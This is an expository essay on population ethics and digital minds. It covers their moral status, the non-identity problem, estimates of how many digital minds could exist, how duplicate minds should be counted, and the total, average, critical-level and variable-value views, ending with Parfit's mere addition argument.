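# Population Ethics and Digital Minds That Could Be Created

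## The question and four cases that test the answers

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist, how many of them there will be and how well they will live. Its usual examples are human, such as a couple deciding whether to have a child or a government considering a policy that will change the birth rate. Digital minds raise the same problems on a much larger scale. A digital mind, as the term is used here, runs on computer hardware and has a life that can go well or badly for it. Nobody has yet shown that one exists. But software can be copied quickly and exactly wherever there is hardware to run it, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue from this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such minds could vastly outnumber human beings within a fairly short time. The good lives those minds might have can outweigh everybody now alive if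 they count morally, but if they don't, a future without digital minds may be no worse for lacking them.

People often confuse the question of whether a digital mind would matter if it existed with the question of whether a mind that does not exist gives anyone a reason to create it. It is consistent to hold that a digital mind would matter as much as any human being and that nobody has any reason to make one. Many people think this way about children. They believe that a child has every claim on its parents once it is born, but that a couple who decide against having a third child have not let that child down.

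Bostrom (2001), in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, holds under separate principles that a mind's moral standing doesn't depend on what it runs on but does depend on whether it is actual or merely potential. The interests of people who already exist should guide the creation of new beings. Once a potential being becomes actual, it joins the moral community and its interests count too.

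The dispute about creation began with the objection that utilitarianism, the theory that we should act for the greatest general happiness, seems to oblige us to have as many happy children as we can. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that it does not, since being born makes no one happier than before. In 1973 he summarised his view by saying that he was in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a part of his book *Reasons and Persons*, made this view harder to accept by describing cases in which a choice does great damage but leaves nobody worse off. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical waste*, extended the debate to space, arguing that each year of delay in settling it leaves a huge number of happy lives unlived. The disagreement continues. Pummer, in *Adding Happy People*, thinks we have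 about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. Narveson, looking back after several decades, had given up utilitarianism but still held that creating someone gives nothing to anyone, because no one exists beforehand to receive it.

### Whether a digital mind would matter

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky borrow the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition of moral status, on which a thing has moral status if it counts in its own right, so that there are ways we may or may not treat it for its own sake. We may crush a rock without considering the rock, but we need a good enough reason to hurt a mouse. They write that moral status is commonly thought to depend on sentience, the capacity for experiences such as pain, and sapience, a set of higher abilities such as self-awareness and responding to reasons.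 On this view, an AI system that could feel pain would be more like a living animal than a wind-up doll, even if it had no language. A system that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have the full moral status of a human being.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky add two principles under which being digital does not lower a mind's moral status. Their Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination holds that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are built from. They defend it by comparison with racism, arguing that whether a being is made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour. The Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination makes the same claim about beings that differ only in how they came into existence. Nobody thinks less of a child because its parents used in vitro fertilisation,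 and even people who oppose human cloning generally accept that a cloned infant would have the same moral status as any other. It is hard to see why deliberate design should lower a program's status if it does not lower a child's.

Both principles apply only to beings with the same function and experience, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky say explicitly that the substrate principle leaves open whether a computer could be conscious. A mind quite unlike a human one might have weaker or stronger claims than ours. Equal status also doesn't mean that everyone owes a being the same things. The makers of a digital mind may have special duties to it, as parents do to their own child. Finally, both principles compare beings that already have minds, so they rule out ranking a digital mind below its exact human counterpart but give no reason to create it.

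### The assumption that some digital minds could have welfare

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The question about possible digital minds arises only if some of them could have welfare. We assume from here on that some could, though this is a large assumption.

The clearest candidate is an emulation, a digital mind that engineers would make by copying the working structure of a particular human brain. In the procedure Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, a laboratory slices and scans the brain finely enough to capture the neurons and their connections. It combines the resulting map with a theory of how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves, then runs the result on a powerful computer. If the procedure worked, the program would have the person's memories and habits of thought, but philosophers disagree about whether it would feel anything. Some think consciousness depends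 on how a system is organised and what it does, so a good enough copy would be conscious. Others think it depends on living tissue, so the copy could talk at length about its happiness and have none. No experiment has settled this, and it is hard to see which one would, because a perfect copy would behave the same way on either view.

Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 publications and found widespread agreement that some artificial entities could warrant moral consideration. The criterion scholars seemed to invoke most often was sentience or consciousness. But Harris and Anthis found the publications by searching for phrases like "robot rights", and people who write about robot rights are not a random sample of people with views on consciousness. Although the review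 is good evidence that scholars take the possibility of conscious AI seriously, it is poor evidence that such AI is possible.

If the assumption is false, digital minds would have no welfare, and any sacrifice of human interests for their sake would be wasted. Most of the subject would disappear, though the old questions about human children would remain. However, some accounts identify welfare with the satisfaction of preferences, and Shulman and Bostrom note that a machine could have preferences, in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. This offers a partial way out, but only to someone who already believes that a preference can matter when nobody feels anything about it.

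### Possible people, the zero level, and what "better" means

Existing people are those alive now. Other people are not alive yet but will exist whatever we choose. Possible people are those who will exist only if we make a particular choice. Likewise, a possible mind is one that will exist only if we choose to create it.

Beings who don't exist yet can still matter morally. Parfit imagines someone leaving broken glass in a wood, where a century later it wounds a child who would have walked there anyway. The person who left the glass has harmed that child, and the delay is no excuse. Bostrom takes the same view of artificial minds, arguing that there is a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will hurt a being who comes into existence tomorrow. The dispute is over beings whose existence depends on the decision being made.

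Whether a mind counts as merely possible or as one that will exist anyway depends on the choice being made. Suppose a company has scheduled a new digital mind to start running next week. The mind will exist whatever an engineer decides about how pleasant its surroundings will be, but it is only a possible mind for the manager who can still cancel the run.

A welfare scale also needs a zero point. Lives above zero are worth living, lives below it, such as a life of unrelieved agony, are bad for those who live them, and a life at zero is neither. On the ordinary view, people who never exist have no welfare level at all, not even zero, which is why philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better for someone than never existing. Parfit thought it defensible either to claim or to deny that causing someone to exist can benefit that person. He also warned that comparisons between lives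 are rough, perhaps even in principle, so any whole number for a life's welfare is a simplification.

An outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. If a woman gives her savings to a hospital and ten strangers recover as a result, the world is better, but she would have done nothing wrong by keeping the money. It can also be wrong to bring about a better outcome, for instance by stealing her savings and giving them to the hospital. A population axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better when they differ in who exists and how many exist. It doesn't by itself tell anyone what they must do, so a person can think that a world with happy digital minds is better than one without them and still deny that anyone has to create them.

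### Parfit's choice between conserving and depleting

Parfit showed that we can't always choose between policies by asking which is best for future people, because the choice can affect who those people will be. If your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they did, that child would have been somebody else. Choosing one large social policy over another changes whom people marry and when they conceive. The effect spreads, and after a century or two nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Parfit illustrates this by asking how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born even if no one had invented railways and motor cars.

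Suppose that a community must either conserve or deplete certain resources. If it depletes them, the quality of life will be slightly higher for two centuries than it would have been under conservation, and then much lower for many centuries. The people alive today will be a little better off. The people of the later centuries will have lives worth living, and they would never have existed under conservation. Depletion therefore benefits them if existence can be a benefit, and even if it can't, depletion doesn't leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On either view the choice is worse for no one who ever lives, but most people who consider the case think there is some moral reason against it.

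This is the non-identity problem. A choice that also changes who will exist may leave future people badly off without making any of them worse off than they would have been. The problem challenges the natural thought that what is bad must be bad for someone, which the philosopher M. A. Roberts calls the person-affecting intuition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*. The intuition implies both that the community does nothing wrong by depleting resources and that the future it produces is no worse. A few philosophers accept these implications, but Parfit thought them very implausible and gave up the intuition.

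Parfit also asked whether it makes any difference that a choice has no victim. In his example, there is money for only one of two medical programmes. The first treats pregnant women for a condition that would otherwise handicap the child they are carrying. The other warns women with a different, temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, because a child conceived now would have the same handicap. With either programme, 1,000 children a year would be born without the handicap instead of with it. Cancelling the treatment would leave 1,000 particular children worse off than they could have been, whereas cancelling the warning would lead to the birth of 1,000 handicapped children who would otherwise not have existed and whose lives are worth living. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He reports knowing some people who reject this judgement and more who accept it.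 This evidence is anecdotal, but he also argues that the children in one group would be no worse off than the children in the other.

In place of the intuition, he offers a modest principle. If two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one in which people have poorer lives is worse, even if they are different people. Bostrom's principles include something similar for artificial minds: if two possible beings would have the same effects on everyone else, the creator should make the one with the better prospects. For a designer, the non-identity problem arises mainly because a sufficiently different design is a different mind. A mind with a mediocre but worthwhile life can't complain that its makers should have given it the better design, because they would then have made a different mind instead.

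But the principle applies only when the numbers are equal. It can rank one set of 1,000 minds against another set of 1,000, but not 1,000 minds against none. Parfit was aware of this gap and used the name Theory X for the missing account that would cover different numbers. He pointed out that several theories agree with his principle when numbers are equal but conflict with one another when they are not. So the depletion case gives a strong reason to care which people exist, even when nobody is worse off, but taken alone it gives no reason to think that more happy people are better than fewer.

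### The four cases

Four invented cases show where the rival answers differ. Each has 100 living humans who start at welfare 1, which sets the unit and means only that their lives are worth living. Each also has 1,000 digital minds, which would have welfare 100 in the cases where the question is whether to create them. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy of a mind may or may not be a new person, so no two of the 1,000 minds here are copies of each other.

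| Case | The 100 living humans | The 1,000 digital minds | Total welfare without and with the digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costless creation | Stay at 1 | Created, at 100 each | 100 and 100,100 |
| Costly creation | Fall from 1 to 0.5 | Created, at 100 each | 100 and 100,050 |
| Replacement | Stay at 1, but the next 100 humans never exist | Created, at 100 each, with the resources those humans would have used | 200 and 100,100 |
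| Sharing | Already exist | Already exist | No creation; the total depends on how they divide one resource |

Costless creation isolates the question because nobody already alive gains or loses. If the world has become better, the new lives themselves must be the reason. Anyone who denies that it has must explain how 100,000 units of welfare can fail to improve it.

In costly creation, each human loses half their welfare but still has a life worth living. Together the humans give up 50 units, and the new minds have 2,000 times that. The humans can object to their loss, whereas the digital minds would never have existed to object if the humans had refused to create them. A mistake about consciousness also does the most direct harm in this case. If the digital minds feel nothing, and welfare requires feeling, the humans have halved their own welfare without creating any.

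In the replacement case, the living lose nothing, but the next 100 humans, who would also have lived at welfare 1, never exist. Their resources support the digital minds instead. As with depletion, no one is worse off than they would have been, so no one has a complaint. At the moment of choice, the missing humans and the minds that take their place are all merely possible. Many people will still dislike this outcome, and they need a reason other than a loss of welfare to any particular person.

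In the sharing case, the 100 humans and the 1,000 digital minds all exist already, and both groups want the same thing, say a limited supply of electricity. Shulman and Bostrom observe that the complications about creating people no longer apply. The remaining question is how to divide the resource when one side is a version of Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets far more out of each resource than its rivals do. A philosopher who gave no weight to merely possible minds cannot dismiss these 1,000 on the same grounds, because they exist. If people carry out costless creation one year and electricity runs short the next, they will then be in the sharing case, whatever they thought about possible minds when they began.

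## How many digital minds there could be and how well they could live

A thousand digital minds is a small number in this subject. Some philosophers work with figures too large to have everyday names, and anyone who adds up welfare needs to know where those figures come from. How good each life could be also matters, since the four cases simply assign every new mind a welfare of 100.

### Bostrom's estimate of possible lives

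In the best-known estimate, Bostrom (2003) imagines a civilisation that has settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and uses its stars to power computers. He calculates from three figures. The supercluster contains about 10^13 (ten trillion) stars, a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10^42 operations a second, and a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer.

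Ten trillion stars at 10^42 operations a second each would provide 10^55 operations a second. Dividing by the 10^17 needed to simulate one person gives 10^38 simulated people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, the supercluster could support 10^38 lives a century, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom adds almost no computing for their surroundings because he thinks a convincing environment would take little extra.

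Bostrom also gives a more cautious estimate without digital minds. If an average star could sustain 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10^23 of them. That is a thousand trillion times smaller than his digital estimate. So if all possible lives count equally, and his inputs are anywhere near right, almost all the possible good lies in digital lives.

Some of these inputs are more certain than others. Astronomers can check the number of stars. The brain figure is a rough conversion, since brains don't perform arithmetic the way computers do. The figure for a star's computing power is the most speculative of the three. Bostrom takes it from an unpublished manuscript by R. J. Bradbury, and it relies on molecular nanotechnology far beyond anything engineers can build. The cautious figure depends on a guess that ten billion people would live around each star, and both figures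 assume that somebody settles other stars.

Bostrom replies that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge. This seems right if the estimates are just too high, since 10^32 lives would remain even if the figure for each star were a million times too large. It is less convincing if simulated brains have no welfare, because then the digital figure is zero however much computing there is. Bostrom also assumes that the lives would be worth living, partly because a civilisation this advanced could probably provide decent conditions. But it might not provide them. The count of possible lives does not depend on the conclusions he goes on to draw about risk and delay.

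### Ways a digital mind could get more from the same resources

A digital life could also be better than a human one, or equally good while using fewer resources. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. Such a being need not have a higher moral status than a human. They describe nine ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, which depend on quite different beliefs about what makes a life go well.

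Copying, low living costs and faster running speeds could increase the total welfare of digital minds on almost any theory of welfare. Because copying is fast, a digital population could grow as much in a few years as a human one does in centuries. Growth could continue for as long as the minds' work paid for the machines they ran on. Shulman and Bostrom also expect rapid turnover. An owner who deletes an old mind can immediately run the newest edition in its place, so many digital minds might be psychologically mature, recently made and about to die. If dying young is a serious loss for a mind that could have lived much longer, a large population of this kind would contain a great deal of loss.

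Digital minds may also be cheap to sustain. They need no food or medicine, and virtual goods generally cost less than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom give a hypothetical example in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom offer little evidence that digital minds would be cheap to sustain, beyond the falling price of computer hardware.

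Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think a humanlike digital mind could run at least thousands of times faster than we do. At a thousand times human speed, it would live through a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Running twice as fast takes roughly twice the hardware, but a digital mind could keep buying more life this way, whereas a human who already has food, shelter and medicine can't buy another thousand years. The extra life can also go to a mind that already exists, so even people who give no weight to possible minds have to take it into account.

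The argument from speed depends on measuring welfare by felt time. In *Welfare and felt duration*, Mogensen examines whether felt time or clock time is the right measure, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists this as an open problem. If clock time is the right measure, a clock year of bliss at a thousand times human speed is worth the same as a year of bliss at human speed.

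Copying is an odd fit among the nine routes. *Questions about and Objections* points out that a large group can have a strong combined claim even if none of its members is especially efficient. A city has a greater claim on a reservoir than a village does, but its residents don't benefit more from each glass of water. Suppose there were a million digital minds for every human, and each got as much from a unit of electricity as a human does. Their combined claim would be a million times ours, but none of them would be a super-beneficiary.

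This objection seems right about copying on its own. Copying raises efficiency only when new minds are also cheap. Someone with spare money can then pay for another whole life, while a human who already has plenty would gain very little from the same amount. But most of the gain in that case is a life that would not otherwise have existed. That is a gain only if possible minds count, so copying can't help settle whether they do.

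### Pleasure, preferences, other goods and mind size

Two of the routes concern pleasure, and they require digital minds to be conscious. Evolution shaped human feelings to keep our ancestors reproducing, not to make them happy. Our enjoyment of food depends on hunger, most other pleasures fade as we get bored, and only a few people can enjoy high status at once. An engineer could build a mind without these limits that spends far more of its time enjoying itself. People could try to change human brains in similar ways, but Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be more expensive, and a radical change might destroy things we value about ourselves.

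More speculatively, a digital mind might feel pleasures stronger than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary reason to think so. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, whereas no single meal affects that chance nearly as much. Evolution would therefore have tended to make the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. A designer could make pleasures as strong as the worst pains, though the same skill might also produce even worse pains.

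*Questions about and Objections* raises two doubts. A mind that never tires of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it. It is also hard to say what makes one individual's pleasure more intense than another's, and the post suggests that every conscious mind may have the same maximum. A commenter replied that we could start with a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes, each of which clearly intensified its experiences. This reply shows how one mind's pleasure could be greater than another's, but the commenter conceded that there may be no fact about how much greater. Anyone who gives a digital mind a welfare of 100 on a scale where humans score 1 assumes that there is such a fact.

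If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, as some theories hold, a designer could give a mind high welfare by giving it preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom's example is a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. A mind that wanted only this would be perfectly satisfied for as long as the galaxy lasted, and satisfying it would take no resources. Many people would deny that this is a good life. Some preference theories would too, because they exclude unreasonable preferences or require that the individual endorse the preference or have feelings about it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could instead give the mind ordinary wants, since close analogues of love, knowledge and achievement would be easy to supply in a virtual world.

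A mind might instead have stronger preferences than ours, but this is harder to make sense of. In the standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed, a utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent chooses whichever gamble has the highest expected number. If we multiply all the numbers by 1,000, the agent makes the same choices. So if one mind's favourite outcome scores 10 and another's scores 10,000, we can't infer from those scores which mind wants its favourite more.

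We could put all agents on a common scale by giving each equal weight, but then hardly any mind could count for more than another, and a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Shulman and Bostrom think that emotion and psychological complexity may also affect how strong a desire is. They give little argument that digital minds would surpass us in these respects, and this route looks like the weakest of the nine.

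Objective list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and moral virtue, make a life go better, and that their value doesn't depend entirely on the person's feelings or wants. Digital minds could perhaps have more of all these goods. They might understand things no human can, maintain many deep friendships for centuries, pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation, and never do anything wrong. On a related view that goes back to Aristotle, a being flourishes by exercising its characteristic capacities. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could at least equal us at this, though they find it less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be. But *Questions about and Objections* notes that a good life may need a balance of different goods. A mind that pursued one to an extreme might have very little of the others.

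The last route is to change the size of the mind. If doubling a mind's hardware made its welfare only 1.5 times as great, two small minds would have more total welfare than one mind twice the size. The same reasoning favours halving the small minds repeatedly, down to the smallest things that count as minds. If doubling the hardware made welfare 2.5 times as great, a few giant minds would be best. Human size would be the most efficient only if the relationship between hardware and welfare happened to change at about our level. Shulman and Bostrom find that suspicious, although they allow that it could make sense if our concept of well-being is tied to human experience. They add that much of the brain does work with little bearing on awareness. For example, a great deal of cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else.

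Shulman and Bostrom argue that having so many routes makes it likely that at least one will work. The stronger part of this argument is that the routes cover several theories of welfare, so rejecting hedonism does not rule them all out. But the routes are not independent. All of them require digital minds to have welfare of some kind, and most require that we can compare it with ours. If either assumption fails, several routes fail together. The figure of 100 in the four cases therefore describes something that may be possible, and the cases require no more than that.

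### Two attempts at a forecast

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 for probability estimates and their reasons. The participants included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. They were asked to count a computer system as a digital mind only if it was capable of subjective experience and had at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

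The median estimates were a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that somebody will eventually create one, with a 20% chance of creation by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked participants to suppose that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how soon the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of various numbers of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. One reason participants gave was that the hardware used to train the first digital mind could run many more.

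Participants disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For a trillion humans, the mean was almost 500 years, even excluding participants who answered "never". Participants also expected little from super-beneficiaries in the near term. When Caviola and Saad asked what share of digital welfare would come from minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind, the most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%. Some participants doubted that welfare rises in proportion to computing power. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. Most participants had some connection with effective altruism, AI safety or the LessWrong forum, where people tend to take the idea seriously.

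*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026), written for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, sets consciousness aside. It counts AI systems that have enough of five observable traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in a complex environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. Shiller makes two estimates. For the first, he guesses how many customers each possible use will attract, including virtual friends, employees, household robots and people in simulated worlds. These guesses add up to the following numbers.

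| Year | Median | Mean | High (97.5th percentile for every use) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 265 million | 2.3 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 5.2 billion | 42.5 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 12.1 billion | 91.3 billion |

The means are far higher than the medians because they include unlikely futures in which companies run huge numbers of digital workers with minds or simulated people. If nearly ten billion humans are alive in 2050, the median is about one digital mind for every seven humans. The high figure is roughly ten digital minds per human, the same ratio as in the four cases.

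For his second estimate, Shiller projects the world's total AI computing power, guesses what fraction will run digital minds, and divides by the amount that one mind needs. In his moderate scenario for 2050, the total is about 3 × 10^25 operations a second. If 0.01% of this goes to digital minds, and each needs as much computing power as a small language model of 2023, about 2.3 billion could run at once. If each needs as much as a human brain, which Shiller puts at 10^15 operations a second, about 3 million could. The estimate thus changes by a factor of 700 depending on how much computing power a mind needs, which is uncertain. Using Shiller's figure for the brain would also make Bostrom's estimate a hundred times larger.

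Shiller's projections also cast doubt on the survey's fastest growth rates. A trillion minds that each needed as much computing as a brain would use 10^27 operations a second. Only the most optimistic of his five scenarios reaches that level by 2050, and even then the minds would need about a third of the world's computing capacity. Better software could reduce the computing each mind needs, as one of Caviola and Saad's participants expected.

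Neither study can show that any digital mind will have welfare. Caviola and Saad collected opinions about whether digital minds will have it, and Shiller's definition would count a billion personable chatbots as digital minds even if they felt nothing. The studies also cannot show that the lives would be good. Caviola and Saad's participants leaned slightly towards expecting digital welfare to be positive overall, but they were far from agreement. Their reasons for pessimism included mistreatment by users and suffering during training.

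### Whether exact copies count once or many times

Anyone who estimates the number of digital minds also has to decide what counts as one mind. Shiller counts roles, so a single model that keeps a hundred people company counts as a hundred virtual friends. It is harder to decide how to count when an operator runs two exact copies of a happy mind at once, with the same inputs and the same states at every moment. The copies run on two computers, but it isn't obvious whether there are two happy experiences or one.

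Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, names two answers to the question of whether running an exact copy of a mind adds a second experience: Duplication and Unification. If Duplication is true, the copy adds a second experience that feels exactly like the first. If Unification is true, there is still only one experience, with two physical bases. Whether there are two persons is a separate question, since one person might have two identical experiences at once.

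Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain and there seems to be nothing wrong with making it, which most people would find hard to accept. He also considers a universe so large that every possible experience already occurs somewhere. If Unification is true, relieving a patient's pain there would not remove that experience from the world, because an identical brain elsewhere would still be having it. We could never change which experiences exist, and much of ethics would lose its point.

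Bruno (2008), on an online mailing list, called this last argument wishful thinking, because we can't infer that experiences multiply just because it would be inconvenient for ethics if they didn't. He also thought that ethics could survive if every experience occurs, because some would still be rarer than others. Everyone agrees on the physical facts here. If there is some further fact about how many experiences exist, Bruno's objection succeeds. But Bostrom thinks that the question gets part of its content from its ethical consequences, and if he is right, it is reasonable to ask which answer makes better sense of our duties.

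*Quantity of experience* also argues that the number of identical experiences can be fractional when a computer has unreliable components or runs partly in parallel.

The answer greatly affects the total. Suppose the 1,000 digital minds in the four cases are all exact copies running in step, rather than distinct minds.

| Case | Total without the digital minds | Total if every copy counts | Total if identical experiences count once |
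|---|---|---|---|
| Costless creation | 100 | 100,100 | 200 |
| Costly creation | 100 | 100,050 | 150 |
| Replacement | 200 | 100,100 | 200 |

If identical experiences count once, the humans in costly creation give up 50 units to create 100, instead of 100,000. Replacement makes no difference to the total. In the sharing case, an operator could switch off 999 of the copies without any loss of welfare, so the digital side would need only enough electricity to run one copy.

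In practice, most copies would soon differ. Two copies of a virtual friend diverge as soon as their users say different things to them, and from then on there are two experiences even under Unification. This is a puzzle for anyone who hopes Unification will keep the numbers down. A planner who ran the best possible life 10^38 times would produce only one life's worth of welfare, but could apparently restore nearly all the rest by changing a single thought in each copy. It is hard to believe that such small changes could add so much welfare, which is part of the appeal of theories like the Saturation View, on which near-duplicates add less value than lives that are really different.

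## Impersonal views: total, average, critical-level and variable-value

An impersonal view ranks outcomes by the welfare in them, regardless of whether they are better or worse for anyone. If we knew how many digital minds there would be and how well each would live, an impersonal view would combine their welfare levels into a single number. Most of the debate concerns four ways of calculating this number. In the formulas, Σw is the sum of everyone's welfare and n is the number of lives.

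| View | Value of a population | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Σw | Add up everyone's welfare |
| Average | Σw / n | Divide the sum by the number of lives |
| Critical-level | Σw − cn | Subtract a fixed level, c, for every life |
| Variable-value | f(n) × Σw / n | Multiply the average by a function of n that grows ever more slowly towards a ceiling |

The total view goes back at least to Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* recounts that he held that utilitarians should want a population to keep growing past the point where average happiness is highest. On the critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above a critical level, c. In the 1980s, Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng described variable-value views, which behave like the total view when there are few people and like the average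 view when there are many. According to Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008), Ng did not accept the version he described and preferred the total view.

The four cases use arbitrary choices of c = 0.1 and f(n) = 1,000n / (n + 1,000), which is close to n for small populations and stays below 1,000.

| Case | Total | Average | Critical-level | Variable-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costless creation | 100 → 100,100 | 1 → 91 | 90 → 99,990 | 91 → 47,667 |
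| Costly creation | 100 → 100,050 | 1 → 91 | 90 → 99,940 | 91 → 47,643 |
| Replacement | 200 → 100,100 | 1 → 91 | 180 → 99,990 | 167 → 47,667 |

All four views favour the digital minds in every case. In the costly creation case, each living human loses half their welfare, yet the average rises from 1 to about 91 because the newcomers are so well off. It would still rise if the humans lost nearly all their welfare, so the average view does not protect existing people. Nearly all impersonal views also favour replacing the next humans, for the same reason.

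A critical-level view would rule out creation that lowers the humans' welfare only if its critical level were above 99.95. At that level, each human life in the example would also count as making the outcome worse by about 99.

In the sharing case, the number of lives, n, is the same however the two groups divide the electricity. All four formulas therefore rank the possible divisions by total welfare, and the best division under each gives the electricity to whoever gains the most welfare from it.

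### Why the total view is attractive

The total view is a natural way to make ethics impartial. A good life seems to be good whoever lives it, wherever and whenever they live, and whatever their mind runs on. Sidgwick called this outlook the point of view of the universe. One way to adopt it is to imagine living through every life in each outcome, an approach that Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) traces to the philosophers C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare. Someone facing 100 modest human lives would presumably be glad to have another 1,000 lives, each a hundred times as good.

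A more technical argument assumes that people we can't affect should not matter to our choices. Suppose we are choosing between two designs for a new digital mind. It would be odd if we first had to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since nothing we do will change their lives. Philosophers call a view separable if it ignores unaffected people in this way. Forethought reports a proof by Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson that, given some standard technical assumptions, the only separable views are critical-level views. The total view is the special case in which the critical level c is zero.

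If we accept separability, we only have to decide where to set c. Zero seems best, because a positive c counts some lives that are worth living as losses, and a negative c counts some lives that are worse than nothing as gains. This seems to me the strongest case for the total view, because it doesn't begin by assuming that more happiness is better.

Huemer argues that we are biased towards people who already exist and undervalue the lives of those who don't. In his example, Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third, who would have a good life but make the couple slightly worse off. A friend says it would be better if they didn't have the child, which sounds reasonable. They have her anyway and name her Sally. Twenty years later, at dinner with the family, the friend says it would have been better had Sally never been born. Most people would find this offensive and wrong,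 but Huemer points out that it is the friend's original claim in the past tense.

This argument is weaker than it seems. The friend's first remark was probably advice about what Jon and Mary had reason to do, not a judgement about which outcome would be better. Someone who shares Bostrom's view of potential beings can also reply that Sally's interests began to count when she was born.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

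The four views differ on lives that are barely worth living. If someone adds a million digital minds at welfare 0.01 to the same 100 humans at welfare 1, without lowering the humans' welfare, the total rises from 100 to 10,100. The average falls from 1 to about 0.01. With c at 0.1, each new mind contributes -0.09, so the critical-level value falls by 90,000. The variable-value figure falls from 91 to 10.

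Many people can accept that these million minds make the world slightly better. It is harder to accept that enough of them would be better than a smaller number of excellent lives. The total after costless creation was 100,100. Eleven million minds at 0.01, with nobody else alive, would have a total of 110,000. On the total view, these eleven million lives are therefore better than a world with 1,000 lives that are each 10,000 times as good.

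Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. In his formulation, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Forethought describes a stronger version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which the larger population also includes people who suffer terribly. A world with 1,000 minds at −100 and twenty-one million minds at 0.01 again has a total of 110,000, so it too is better according to the total view.

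Huemer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and offers four reasons to distrust our dislike of it. First, when we compare the two worlds, we tend to imagine living in them and prefer the excellent life, without taking into account how many people there are. Second, we can't picture large numbers, so a billion lives feel much like a million. Third, we are bad at seeing how small amounts add up. If we could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, and hardly anyone guesses close to this. Fourth, we struggle to imagine a life that is only just good. We may think we are picturing a life at welfare level 2 when we are picturing one at −1.

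These explanations are plausible, and they mean that a feeling of repugnance is, by itself, only weak evidence against the conclusion. They don't show that the conclusion is true. The last explanation should also worry anyone who plans to create minds near the zero level. If we can't reliably tell a slightly good life from a slightly bad one in imagination, we may not be able to do so with a real digital mind either. If the million minds turn out to be at −0.01 instead of 0.01, their creator will have produced 10,000 units of misery by mistake. So even on the total view, there is a practical reason to aim well above zero.

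### Parfit's mere addition argument

Parfit disliked the Repugnant Conclusion, but he also found a powerful argument for it. He compared a population of very happy people with a second one, in which those people are just as happy and some extra people have worthwhile lives. Parfit called this change mere addition, and it is hard to see how it could make the world worse. In a third population, the same people as in the second are all equally well off, and their average welfare is higher than in the second. The third population therefore seems better than the second. But everyone in it is worse off than the people in the first, and if we repeat the steps enough times, we end up with a vast population of lives barely worth living.

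Huemer gives a shorter version in which the original people also gain from the addition.

| World | Who lives in it | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | The same 1 million at 101, and 99 million more at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | The same 100 million people, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

A+ seems better than A because all the original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living. Z seems better than A+ because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A. This argument does not rely on the premise that we should add up welfare.

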